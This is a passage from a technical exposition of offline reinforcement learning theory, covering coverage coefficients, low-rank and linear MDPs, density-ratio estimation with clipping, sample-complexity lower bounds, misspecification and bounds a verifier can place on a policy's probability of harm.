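Uehara and Sun use the ratio π(a | s)/π_b(a | s). Uehara and colleagues use the largest value of 1/π_b(a | s), which is never smaller than that ratio. If both policies choose emergency braking 2% of the time, π/π_b is 1 for that action and 1/π_b is 50. The larger quantity doesn't depend on π, which makes it convenient for theorems that must hold for every policy at once. It equals |A| when the behaviour policy picks uniformly among |A| actions.

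Neither version depends on P*, so a verifier who knows the behaviour policy can calculate ω. In many real datasets, ω will be infinite. If a hospital's protocol always prescribes drug A in a certain condition, ω is infinite for a policy that prescribes drug B in that condition, however much data the hospital collects.

Changing the policy increases the error much less here than in importance sampling over whole runs, where 20 action ratios of 10 would multiply to 10²⁰. Each step's error contains the square root of a single ratio, and these errors add across steps by the simulation lemma.

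The bound on error under another policy grows again if the current observation doesn't determine the state. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning with Tractable Planning in Low-Rank POMDP* (2023) generalises the argument to policies that remember the last L steps by going back L steps instead of one, so correcting for the actions means multiplying L ratios. When the state is fully observed, going back one step is enough even if rewards change from round to round, as in *Learning Adversarial Low-rank Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition and Full-information Feedback* (2023).

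The other assumption is that ρ comes from actual runs. If someone has deleted everything that happened after each near-miss, some recorded transitions lead to states from which the data contain no transitions, and the step from E_ρ[G²] back to E_ρ[g²] fails.

### Why nobody needs to know the true features

The learner never uses φ* in this argument. The inequality is a fact about the true system and holds with certainty for every bounded g, so we can apply it to the error of a model with completely different features. The only uncertain part is the bound on E_ρ[g²], which holds with high probability by the likelihood guarantee. A verifier still can't calculate the resulting bound, because C_π depends on φ* and on the policy's true visits.

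A second version of the inequality applies inside the learned model. Let d̂^π be the policy's occupancy under P̂. Since P̂ factors through φ̂, the derivation works with φ̂ and μ̂ in place of φ* and μ*, up to the last step. There, Ĝ is the expected value of g after a transition drawn from P̂, but the recorded next states came from P*. The two expectations differ by at most B times the total variation distance, so

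E_ρ[Ĝ²] ≤ 2E_ρ[G²] + 2B²·E_ρ[TV(P̂, P*)²] ≤ (2ω/γ)·E_ρ[g²] + 4B²ζ.

The extra term arises from working inside an imperfect model. It makes this version depend on the likelihood guarantee, even if g is unrelated to the model's error.

| | In the true system | In the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | d^π | d̂^π |
| Features | φ* | φ̂ |
| Holds | always | when the likelihood guarantee holds |
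| Can a verifier estimate the average root? | no | yes |
| Use in Uehara and colleagues' proofs | bounding the loss against a comparison policy by C_π | showing that a penalised value is nearly pessimistic |

Each version matches one form of the simulation lemma. Proofs of pessimism use visits in the learned model, because the planner computes its values and penalties there. Proving that the chosen policy does almost as well as another policy requires the other policy's visits in the true system. In that proof, Uehara and colleagues apply the true-system version twice, once to the model's error and once to the penalty. The penalty depends on φ̂, but the argument requires only that it be a bounded function of the state-action pair.

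The action ratio also accounts for the misleading features from the previous section, where a learned map gave an unseen pair the features of a common mode. If the behaviour policy never takes that pair's action, ω is infinite and the inequality gives no finite bound. If the policy sometimes takes the action, the pair has positive probability under ρ, so a large error there raises the average error on the data.

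### Covering directions covers the states that follow

A policy's past affects its next state only through the d numbers in φ*. In the three-mode example, suppose a policy always goes through mode 2, as 10% of the data do. Its next states come from the same distribution as a tenth of the recorded next states. The policy's density ratio over next states is therefore at most 10, even if there are a billion possible next states and none appears twice in the data.

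The same idea works for general features. Let S be any set of next states, and let ρ⁺(S) be the share of recorded transitions that land in it. The probability of landing in S after a pair is linear in φ*, so the definition of C_π gives

probability that π lands in S ≤ √(C_π·ρ⁺(S)).

The square root comes from comparing squares, since the square of a probability is at most the probability itself. If C_π = 4 and 0.01% of recorded transitions land in some set of states, the policy lands there at most 2% of the time. A policy with finite C_π can't land in states that have zero probability as next states in the data.

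The density ratio can still be large at some states, but the policy rarely visits them. Let S be the set of states that the policy reaches more than C times as often as the data do. Then ρ⁺(S) is less than 1/C times the policy's probability of landing in S. Substituting this into the inequality shows that the policy lands in S with probability at most C_π/C. With C_π = 3, at most 3% of its next states have a density ratio above 100. This suggests working with density ratios after all and discarding the few visits where they are too large.

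### Estimating visits forward in time

Huang, Chen and Jiang (2023) take this approach in *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features*. They assume the learner knows μ instead of φ, and call μ the density features because every policy's distribution over next states is linear in it. Their algorithm, FORC, estimates these distributions from the first step to the last.

It might seem natural to predict d_h^π(s) from the next state by regression. This gives the wrong answer, because a regression averages over the preceding states in the proportions in which the data contain them. FORC predicts density ratios instead. Let w_h(s) = d_h^π(s)/ρ_h(s). Among recorded transitions that land in s', the average of

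w_h(s)·π(a | s)/π_b(a | s)

is exactly d_{h+1}^π(s')/ρ_h⁺(s'), where ρ_h⁺ is the distribution of recorded next states. The data proportions cancel. FORC estimates ρ_h⁺ by maximum likelihood and multiplies by it to recover the policy's distribution. The algorithm requires π_b, or an estimate of it from the recorded actions.

### Clipping and lost mass

If the data miss some of the policy's visits, these ratios are infinite. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate a clipped occupancy d̄, with one threshold C_x for states and another C_a for actions. It starts from the true starting distribution. At each step,

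1. reduce d̄_h(s) to C_x·ρ_h(s) wherever it is larger,
2. reduce π(a | s) to C_a·π_b(a | s) wherever it is larger,
3. move what is left through the true transitions to get d̄_{h+1}.

For example, suppose a state accounts for 2% of the policy's visits and 0.1% of the data. With C_x = 5, clipping keeps 0.5% and discards 1.5%. Suppose also that the policy takes an action there 20% of the time and the behaviour policy takes it 1% of the time. With C_a = 10, clipping also discards half of the visits that use that action.

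The algorithm doesn't rescale the mass left after clipping to sum to 1, so d̄ never exceeds the true occupancy at any state. If no ratio exceeds its threshold, d̄ equals the true occupancy. Otherwise, d̄ sums to less than 1, and the shortfall is the total mass clipped so far. For example, clipping 0.1% at each of ten steps leaves a total of 99%.

For ordinary rewards, ignoring the lost mass gives a pessimistic value. For harm, the verifier should count all of it as harmful. This requires a record of past harm in the state, which at most doubles d. If the estimate d̂ differs from d̄ by at most ε, summing absolute differences over states, then

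probability of harm ≤ 1 − d̂(unharmed at the end) + ε.

With 99.3% of the estimated mass unharmed at the end and ε = 0.2%, the probability of harm is at most 0.9%. This bound holds whether the missing 0.7% comes from predicted harm or from clipping.

Higher thresholds discard less but require more data. Up to logarithmic factors, FORC needs on the order of

dH·(Σ_h C_x·C_a)²·log(1/δ)/ε²

trajectories. The proved constants are very large. With d = 3, H = 20, C_x = 3, C_a = 2, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the regression part of the proof asks for about 8 quadrillion transitions per step.

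Huang and colleagues also prove that the lost mass changes by at most the total change in the thresholds, and they take this to mean that slightly wrong thresholds do little harm. The bound supports this only for very small changes. Raising one threshold from 5 to 6 is a total change of 1, and the lost mass can never change by more than 1 anyway.

### Keeping two errors apart

The estimate d̂ can differ from the true occupancy because of noise in the regressions or because clipping has removed mass. Huang and colleagues bound the two errors separately. The noise from each step carries over to the next without growing, whatever the data cover, so the total error from noise is a sum over steps.

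The separation matters most when FORC is used to collect data. At each step, the exploration algorithm picks d policies whose estimated occupancies span all the others, and uses them to gather the next data. Estimation errors make the coverage imperfect, so some clipping is unavoidable. If we track only the total difference between d̂ and d^π, the bound on it grows by a factor of 1 + d at every step. With d = 3, the bound grows about a trillionfold over 20 steps.

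When the lost mass and the regression error are tracked separately, the lost mass grows at each step by at most 4d times the largest regression error from the previous step. The regression error doesn't depend on the lost mass, so the two don't compound each other. The exploring algorithm needs on the order of d⁵|A|²H⁵·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² trajectories to estimate the occupancies of every policy in a class Π.

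The approach also works when the density features μ are unknown. If a finite class of candidates contains the true μ, the amount of data required depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The learner needs no class of candidates for φ, so this is a weaker assumption than the one maximum likelihood makes about the whole transition model.

Knowing μ is much less useful for choosing a policy from scratch, because μ doesn't show where each action leads. Huang and colleagues show that unless the class of policies is restricted, the data required can grow in proportion to the number of states. A verifier with a fixed policy avoids this problem, because the policy already specifies the actions.

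## Where good coverage is not enough

The guarantees so far assume that the transition probabilities factor through the features. A weaker assumption is that a policy's values are linear in φ, whatever the transitions look like. This is enough to estimate the policy's value over a single step, but over many steps the estimate can be badly wrong, even when the data cover every direction in feature space equally well.

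### Linear values and even coverage

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, make two generous assumptions:

- For every policy, the expected reward still to come after taking action a in state s is a linear function of known features φ(s, a).
- Feature vectors have length at most 1, and the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ρ is 1/d at every step, which is as large as it can be.

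The eigenvalue bound then implies that C_π is at most d for every policy. They prove that any algorithm may still need on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With d = 10 and H = 20, that is about 10¹⁴ samples.

With d = 10, the system behind this result has five ordinary states, one special state and two actions at each step. We can call the actions "jump" and "stay". Jumping always leads to the next step's special state. Staying leads from each state to its counterpart at the next step. Every run starts in the special state and both actions keep it there, so all policies have the same value.

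The data contain each ordinary state equally often with each action. Each of these ten state-action pairs has its own coordinate, so Σ_ρ is a tenth of the identity matrix. The data contain no transitions out of the special state. Its feature vector is √5 times the average of the five "jump" vectors, so if values are linear, its value must be √5 times the average value of jumping.

This holds because ordinary states give no reward until the last step, when they give +1 or −1 with an average of r₀, while the special state gives fixed rewards proportional to r₀. These fixed rewards make the special state's value √5·r₀ at the last step, 5r₀ one step earlier, and 5^{H/2}·r₀ at the first step.

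The policy's value is 0 in a system where r₀ is zero and 1 in a system where r₀ is 5⁻¹⁰, about one ten-millionth. The recorded data from the two systems differ only in the last-step rewards, which average r₀. Detecting a difference of size r₀ takes about 1/r₀² observations, which here is about 10¹⁴.

For this dataset, the coverage coefficient C_π is 10, but the coefficient C_∞ is infinite because the data contain no transitions from the state where the policy spends all its time.

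The difficulty does not depend on unknown rewards. Wang and colleagues also construct a version with random transitions, in which the rewards are deterministic and occur at only two final states. Choosing a good policy can be just as hard as evaluating one. If the first decision is whether to take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or enter the system above, choosing correctly requires knowing whether that system is worth 0 or 1.

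### How the error multiplies

The natural method is to run regressions backwards from the last step, as in pessimistic value iteration but without the penalty. With N samples per step, each recorded pair gets N/10 samples, so the estimated last-step reward at each pair has a standard error of about √(10/N). The prediction for the special state combines five independent estimates and has a standard error of the same size.

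One step earlier, jumping from any of the five ordinary states leads to the same special state, so all five estimates have its error, E. The regression predicts the special state's value as √5 times their average, so the error there is √5·E. The error is multiplied by √5 again at each earlier step.

The error grows by a factor of about 4.4 million over the remaining 19 steps. With a million samples per step, the standard error is 0.003 at the last step and about 14,000 at the first, although the value being estimated is either 0 or 1. The estimate is right on average, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon.

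The regression works if the data are close enough to what the policy would produce. Wang and colleagues take the recorded next states, let the policy choose the next action, and compare the covariance matrix of the resulting features with that of the next step's data. C_h is the largest ratio between the two matrices in any direction. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of all the C_h. The product of twenty such factors is 6.7 if each is 1.1 and about a million if each is 2.

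In discounted problems, even unlimited data can be insufficient. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mention an earlier result of this kind that needs only two states. In a simple example, the only recorded state, A, gives no reward and always leads to B. State B repeats forever and gives an unknown reward. If the single feature is γ at A and 1 at B, the value is linear, because A's value is γ times B's. The data cover the only feature direction but contain no information about B's reward.

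Supervised learning normally assumes that the function class contains the target function. Jiang and Xie note that this assumption is often not enough in reinforcement learning.

### Why linear transitions escape

In the six-state example, jumping from an ordinary state leads to the next special state with probability 1. If transition probabilities were linear in the features, the probability of reaching that next state from the current special state would be √5 (about 2.24), which is more than 1. So this system is not a linear MDP with these features.

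In any linear MDP, next-state probabilities sum to 1 at every state-action pair, so if one pair's feature vector is a weighted sum of other pairs' vectors, the weights must also sum to 1. The weights sum to √5 in the six-state example and 1/γ in the two-state example, so neither is a linear MDP with its given features.

Linear transitions also keep errors from multiplying across steps. Even if V̂_{h+1}, the estimate for the next step, is wrong, its expected value after (s, a) is exactly linear in φ, because in a linear MDP this is true of every function of the next state. With enough data, the regression recovers that expected value wherever the data cover the features. The error in V̂_{h+1} enters only as an average over next states, which cannot exceed the largest error among them. Each step's regression also adds some new error.

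This protection disappears if we know only that the policies' value functions are linear. The regression is well specified when V̂_{h+1} is exactly right. Once V̂_{h+1} contains an error, its expected value at the next state may no longer be linear in φ, and the regression can scale that error by any factor when it extrapolates to unrecorded pairs.

Policy completeness, a weaker condition than linear transitions, is enough for evaluating one policy. It holds if, for every linear function of the features, the function's expected value at the next step, with the policy choosing the next action, is linear in the current features. Golowich and Moitra (2024) note in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that requiring this for every policy is equivalent to assuming a linear MDP, provided each state has at least two different feature vectors.

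Foster and colleagues point out that adding a single function to a class can make the class incomplete, so more features can make a method worse. Transitions that are linear in the original features stay linear when more are added, because the factorisation can give the new features zero weight. However, the data may not cover the new directions.

### Over-coverage

Foster and colleagues prove that bounding the density ratio, which is infinite in the six-state example, does not solve the problem. In their construction, concentrability is at most 16 for all policies at once, and the learner has a list of just two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for every policy. The number of samples required still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 50 on/off sensor readings, there are 2^50 possible states, and the cube root is about 100,000.

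Only the first decision matters. One action has a known payoff, and the other leads to a random state in a hidden subset of the intermediate states. States in this subset lead to X or Y. The remaining intermediate states lead to Z or Y. No policy can reach them, but the data contain all intermediate states equally often.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
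| Probability of X from a state in the subset | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from a state outside it | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Next states recorded from intermediate states (X, Y, Z) | 12.5%, 50%, 37.5% | 12.5%, 50%, 37.5% |

If X is unsafe, the second action leads to harm 25% of the time in System 1 and 50% of the time in System 2, but the overall frequencies in the data are the same. The learner can tell the systems apart only if the same intermediate state appears in the data more than once, for example as a destination of the second action and then as the start of another transition. Such repeats are rare when there are many states.

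The value functions don't help find the subset. The reward is 1 at X and 0 at Y, and the reward at Z makes all intermediate states equally valuable. The data contain no transitions from Z, so they don't reveal that reward.

Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage, because the irrelevant records make the relevant ones hard to pick out. Estimating the chance of X would be easy without the records from unreachable states, but the learner doesn't know which records those are.

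Real data come from running policies, which cannot visit unreachable states. A second theorem covers this case with states that are common in the data but rarely reached at the step that matters. If C bounds concentrability, the number of samples required is then at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities: roughly the cube root of the number of states, 2^{C/32}, and 2^{1/(1−γ)}. This bound is weaker in practice, because 2^{C/32} reaches a million only when C is 640.

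A linear MDP with known features avoids the problem because states inside and outside the subset have different next-state distributions, so they must have different feature vectors. The learner can find the records whose features match those of the second action's destinations and count how often X follows.

Low rank alone doesn't help a learner who has to find the features. The transition matrix in this construction has rank 5 regardless of the number of states. But as in the earlier rank-2 example, a model class that allows for every possibility is so large that the likelihood guarantee requires data proportional to the number of states.

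### Knowing the best value is not enough

Many practical algorithms estimate only the optimal value function, which gives the most reward obtainable after each state and action. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, ask whether completeness is enough to make this approach work when the data cover only the optimal policy. Completeness here means that the learner has a class containing the result of one step of exact planning from each candidate value function.

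They show that it does not, using another system with hidden groups. The learner first chooses between two actions, without knowing which is which. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the other does so with probability 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads to a random state in a large group B, and the other leads to a random state in a large group A. At the end of the run, the learner chooses among three actions. After group B, the action z gives a reward of 1. After group A, z gives 0, one of the other two actions gives 1, and the remaining one gives −2. Of these three final actions, the data contain only z.

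The highest total reward obtainable from either group is 1, so the optimal value function is the same for every state in both. A cautious learner should find the first action that leads to group B and then choose z. It can identify that action from the small difference in first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or by matching states across records, which takes a number of samples that is about the square root of the number of states.

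If Δ is 0.001 and there are a trillion states, both routes take about a million samples. With fewer samples, the learner can only guess at random, which loses about 0.5 on average. In simpler problems, a learner that confused two actions whose values differ by 0.001 would lose only 0.001.

The learner in this example has only four candidate value functions, so the difficulty is choosing a safe policy from them. Suppose that, for a single decision, one candidate gives action x a value of 1 and action y a value of 0, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. A common pessimistic method selects the candidate whose best value is lowest, which is the second, and then takes that candidate's best action, y. If the first candidate is correct, this loses 1. Choosing the action with the highest worst-case value selects x instead, which loses at most 0.02.

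Liu and colleagues give conditions that make learning possible again. One is a clear gap between the best action and the others. Another is a regulariser, a term that penalises policies for moving away from a reference policy. Either condition also requires a way to control the estimation error, such as completeness.

A verifier with a transition model avoids part of this difficulty, because they can compute the value of any fixed policy in each plausible model. Optimal value functions generally don't contain that information. Linear transitions with known features also reveal the hidden groups, since the two groups lead to different states.

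### When transitions are only nearly linear

No real system is exactly linear in a chosen set of features. Suppose that for every function V of the next state with values between 0 and 1, the expected value of V after (s, a) is

φ(s, a)·θ + e(s, a),

where |e(s, a)| is at most ε. The consequences depend on whether this holds at every pair or only at the recorded ones.

If the assumption about e holds only at recorded pairs, the error elsewhere has no useful limit. In the three-mode example, the linear formula gives a 2.5% chance of harm at the unseen pair u, but without an assumption about e at u, the true chance could be anything from 0 to 100%.

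Extrapolation can magnify small deviations from the linear formula on the data, even if the formula is exact everywhere else. Suppose the features are a constant and a car's speed, and the data contain speeds of 50 and 51 km/h. The feature vector at 100 km/h is 50 times the one at 51 minus 49 times the one at 50. Deviations of ε in opposite directions at the two recorded speeds therefore become an error of 99ε at 100 km/h. If ε is 0.1 percentage points, the error is 9.9 points. The error keeps growing with distance from the data.

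Now suppose the limit ε holds at every pair. The ridge regression error acquires one new term,

φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_ie_i,

where e_i is the deviation at the i-th recorded pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this term is at most

√(Σ_i (φᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i)²) · √(Σ_i e_i²) ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · ε√K.

The inequality uses the fact that Λ is at least Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ in every direction. As the number of records K grows, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) shrinks like 1/√K in covered directions, which cancels the √K. Adding the deviation at the pair itself gives a limit of

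ε(1 + √(φᵀΣ_ρ⁻¹φ))

on the error that remains with unlimited data. Averaged over a policy's visits, this is at most ε(1 + √(d·C_π)).

At u, the limit is about 2.7ε. The earlier ten-step certificate allowed an error of 0.06 percentage points per step. To stay within that allowance for a policy that always encounters features like those of u, the transitions would have to be linear to within about 0.02 percentage points everywhere, even with unlimited data.

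*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* shows that when rewards are at most 1 per step and both rewards and transitions are linear to within ζ at every pair, every policy's value function is linear to within 2Hζ. Values therefore move away from linear only gradually as errors in the transitions grow.

Some magnification of ε seems unavoidable with a practical amount of data. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) cites a result that reducing a policy's loss to a constant times ε can require a number of trajectories exponential in d. The result applies to learners that fit transition models as well as those that fit values.

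### Errors that collect in rare regions

Least squares can concentrate its errors in the states a new policy visits. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even with unlimited data and only two candidate functions.

Suppose one candidate model is wrong by 2 percentage points everywhere, and another is wrong by slightly less than 20 points in a region that contains 1% of the data and exactly right elsewhere. Least squares picks the second because its mean squared error is slightly smaller. For a policy that spends all its time in that region, the predictions are then off by almost 20 points, although the first candidate would have been off by only 2. In general, the squared error can grow from ε² to C_∞·ε².

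They fix this by comparing two candidates only where the two predictions differ by at least 3ε. In the example, this threshold is 6 points, which excludes the 99% of the data where the second candidate is slightly better. On the rest, the second candidate is clearly worse, so the method chooses the first. With enough data, this method keeps the squared error within a constant times ε², whatever C_∞ is.

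The method requires some candidate to be accurate to within ε everywhere. If a candidate's error is known to be small only on average over the data, no method that returns a member of the class can avoid the magnification in general. The method also requires bounded density ratios. Earlier lower bounds imply that magnification is unavoidable under weaker coverage conditions that only limit how much prediction errors grow from the data to the policy.

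A learner can estimate values much more accurately if it can identify individual states as well as observe their features. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) compares the best possible estimator with the best linear approximation to the value function, assuming unlimited data. If the data cover every state and the learner can tell states apart, it can match the best linear approximation exactly, because it can first reconstruct the whole transition model.

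A learner with access only to the features may be unable to reduce its largest error at any state below 1/(2(1 − γ)) times that of the best approximation, which is 50 times when γ = 0.99. If the data also miss some states, the ratio can be infinite, as in the two-state example above.

Choosing a policy can be more sensitive to misspecification than evaluating one. Golowich and Moitra measure misspecification as the largest distance ε between the result of applying one step of planning to a linear value function and the linear function nearest to that result. Their algorithm's loss grows like √ε, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root in general. An ε of 0.0001 can therefore lead to a loss on the order of 0.01.

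This happens because a tiny change in features can switch which action looks best, and the new action may lead in a direction that the data don't cover. The lower bound compares the learner with a policy that is covered but not optimal. It is still unknown whether the square root is also necessary when the comparison policy is optimal.

### Experiments from 2021

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested whether errors multiply in practice when the features are good, in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*. For each of six standard simulated control tasks, they trained a neural network by letting it interact with the task, took the final policy as the target, and used the last hidden layer of the value network as features.

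The offline data always included a million samples from the target policy, plus added samples from random behaviour or weaker policies. The table shows the root-mean-square error of least-squares temporal difference learning, a standard linear method, as the amount of random data grew.

| Task | Target policy's data only | With 0.5 million random samples | With 1 million | With 2 million | Average true value |
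|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 | 321 |
| Walker2d | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 | 337 |

With the most random data, the error is about 5% of the average value on Hopper and 20% on Walker2d. Poor coverage can't explain these errors, because the target policy supplied at least a third of every dataset, which kept the density ratio to roughly 3 at most. More likely, the features could represent the target policy's values but were not complete, so the added transitions forced the regression to fit targets that were not linear in the features.

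Another method, fitted Q-iteration, repeatedly fits a regression to the reward plus the current estimate of the next value. Wang and colleagues tested it on 24 combinations of task and weaker policy, each time using data from the target policy and that weaker policy. In 19 of them, the error in the target policy's estimated value was larger than the measured difference in value between the two policies. In nine, the error exceeded 1,000. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because the experimenters chose the regularisation strength that gave the smallest true error, which a verifier couldn't do.

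The previous experiment concerned value estimates. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured the errors of learned transition models directly. They trained groups of neural networks on recorded movements of two simulated robots and computed several uncertainty penalties, mostly from disagreement among the networks. These penalties are heuristics and may be smaller than the model's error.

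The first test used recordings from other policies. For the second, the experimenters trained policies inside the learned model without a penalty and selected those whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed the states and actions from these policies' runs in the learned model in the real simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true squared error, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

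| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level predicted by any network | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
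| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The best penalties ranked the errors fairly well, but on HalfCheetah they did worse on the policies that exploited the model, which matter most for safety. They were also poor at identifying the largest errors. When Lu and colleagues used the ensemble standard deviation to find the worst 1% of errors, its average precision was 0.25, so roughly three in four of its alarms were false. The ensemble standard deviation still did far better than chance, and a planner can benefit from it, but it doesn't give a verifier an upper bound on the error.

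Distance from the data did not reliably indicate model error. The penalties detected inaccurate predictions better than unfamiliar inputs, and they could be low far from any recorded pair. These low penalties were sometimes justified, because the models were accurate at some distant points. Errors along a simulated run also came in spikes, and the model could predict accurately again after a spike.

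But Lu and colleagues also point to a known weakness of neural networks, which can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal features. Every network in the group may then represent an unfamiliar input much like a familiar one, and the networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

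## What can be certified about uncovered states and policies

If two transition models agree at every state-action pair that can appear in the data but disagree elsewhere, every possible dataset is equally likely under both. More data from the same source or a better algorithm therefore won't help distinguish them. A verifier can rule one out only by adding an assumption or collecting different data.

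### The smallest possible uncertainty

The disputed region is the set of pairs where the models differ, and η is the probability that the target policy enters it within H steps, before any harm occurs. Both models give the same η because they are identical until the policy enters the region. They can differ only after entry, so their harm probabilities differ by at most η. The difference is exactly η if harm after entry is certain under one model and impossible under the other.

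An upper bound on harm must hold under either model. If η is 3%, a bound that is correct 95% of the time must be at least 3% in 95% of datasets, even if the true system never causes harm. Any single estimate is off by at least 1.5 percentage points under one of the two models. Jin and colleagues use the term "intrinsic uncertainty" for the loss that arises when the data don't cover the optimal policy's path.

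The chance of entering the region can be much larger than the share of time spent there. A policy that spends 0.1% of its steps in the disputed region may enter it in 2% of 20-step runs, if each visit lasts one step. What happens after entry may also affect the rest of the run. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, construct discounted systems in which both effects occur. If the optimal policy spends at most a small share ε of its discounted time at unrecorded pairs, any policy learned from the data alone can lose at least

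R_max·ε / (4(1 − γ)² log(1/(1 − γ))),

where R_max is the largest reward for one step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1%, the loss is about 0.54·R_max.

Rare events cause a similar problem even at state-action pairs with plenty of data. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin that has only ever landed tails. The probability of eventually getting heads is 0 if heads is impossible and 1 if it has any chance on each flip, and no finite number of tails is enough to tell which is the case.

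Over a fixed horizon, we can bound the probability of an outcome that has never been observed. If a coin lands tails 10,000 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that the chance of heads is at most 0.03% per toss, and hence at most 0.6% over 20 tosses. For an unlimited horizon, the verifier needs to know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1%, then 459 observations of a state-action pair give a 99% chance of having seen any particular next state that can follow it.

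### What structure adds at u, v and w

In the three-mode example, the data contain nothing about the pairs u, v and w. The table gives the possible probabilities of harm at the next step, ignoring sampling error.

| Pair | φ | Harm if φ is known | Harm without structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.5% | 0 to 100% |
| v | (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 2.3% to 7.3% | 0 to 100% |
| w | (0, 0, 1) | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

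The lower end of v's interval is the harm rate if the missing mode never causes harm, and the upper end is the rate if it always does. The interval is enough to certify that harm at v is below 10%, but not that it is below 5%. Outside knowledge can narrow the interval. For example, if engineers can show that the missing mode causes harm at most 20% of the time, the upper end falls to 3.3%.

The uncertainty grows over several steps. If a policy encounters v's features at each of ten steps, its total probability of harm is between 21% and 53%.

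For general linear features, the verifier can find each interval by using linear programming to minimize and maximize φ·θ over the vectors θ that match the covered directions and keep every pair's harm probability between 0 and 1. In this example, the third coordinate of θ must lie between 0 and 1 because it is the harm probability at w. If w didn't exist and the features weren't mode probabilities, that coordinate could be larger, and the usual limit of √d on the length of θ would allow the harm probability at v to be anywhere from 0 to about 11%.

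If the verifier has to learn φ, the interval must include every value possible under any feature map that fits the data, so even the interval for u may be 0 to 100%.

### Filling in a table of values

A different kind of low-rank structure can also determine values for state-action pairs missing from the data. *Matrix Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (Xi, Yu and Chen, 2023) puts the values for each step in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. If this table has rank 1, the ratio between two actions' values is the same in every state. Suppose action A causes harm 2% of the time in state 1 and 3% in state 2, and action B causes harm 4% of the time in state 1. Then B must cause harm 6% of the time in state 2, even if nobody has tried it there.

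The pattern of missing entries matters as much as their number. Suppose the data contain only A in state 1, with 2% harm, and B in state 2, with 6% harm. Rank 1 then implies only that the two missing probabilities multiply to 0.0012, so either could be anything from 0.12% to 100%.

Xi and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are a sum of a few terms that separate the current state from the action, either all of the form u(s', s)·w(a) or all of the form u(s)·w(s', a). They also assume that the reward table has low rank. A low-rank MDP instead separates the current state and action from the next state, which doesn't make the table of values low-rank.

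The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each recorded state-action pair, it adds the reward to the average estimated value of the next state. It then chooses a complete table that agrees with these sums, preferring tables with a small max norm, which stays limited when the rank is low.

The error bound depends on how closely a distribution over recorded pairs can imitate the target policy's visits. Xi and colleagues write both distributions as tables and measure the largest singular value of their difference. The smallest value that any distribution over recorded pairs can achieve is the operator discrepancy. With unlimited data, the error in the policy's value is at most

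2H√(d|S||A|) · (sum of the discrepancies over all steps).

This is zero if the data include every pair the policy visits, and it stays finite even if the concentrability C_∞ is infinite. But if the policy always takes an action that was never recorded in any state, the table has an entire empty column that cannot be filled. The bound is then useless because it exceeds H, the largest possible value.

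Xi and colleagues' most favourable example has n states and n actions, and every transition leads to a uniformly random state. In each state, the behaviour policy and the target policy each choose uniformly from their own random set of m actions. The sets may hardly overlap, but the error is still at most a constant times H²√(d log(nH)/m). With H = 10, d = 3, a constant of 1 and half of all actions in each set, this bound falls below 1% of the value range only when each set has more than about 63 million actions.

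With limited data, the bound also includes a sampling error, and the discrepancy is the difference between the policy's visits and the actual data proportions. The discrepancy can then be positive even if every pair occurs in the data.

A verifier also has to find the discrepancy, which depends on the policy's true visits. Xi and colleagues avoid this by considering only policies close to the behaviour policy. The difference they allow shrinks by a factor of √(d|S|²|A|) for each step further from the end. With d = 3, 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the policy at the first step must be about 10⁵² times closer to the behaviour policy than at the last. This problem doesn't arise for a single decision, because the starting states and the policy determine the visits.

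### Whether a verifier can check coverage

If the features are known, a verifier can estimate Σ_ρ from the records, but the relative condition number C_π also depends on which states and actions the policy would actually visit. Jiang and Xie note that such coefficients are therefore generally inaccessible. A verifier who knows the distribution of starting states can calculate C_π for the first step, but later steps depend on the true transition probabilities, and the verifier is trying to check how accurately the model estimates those.

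Running the policy in the learned model gives an estimate of Σ_π, but the estimate can be misleading. If P̂ gives zero probability to a rare transition that leads out of the recorded region, the estimated C_π may be small when the true C_π is infinite.

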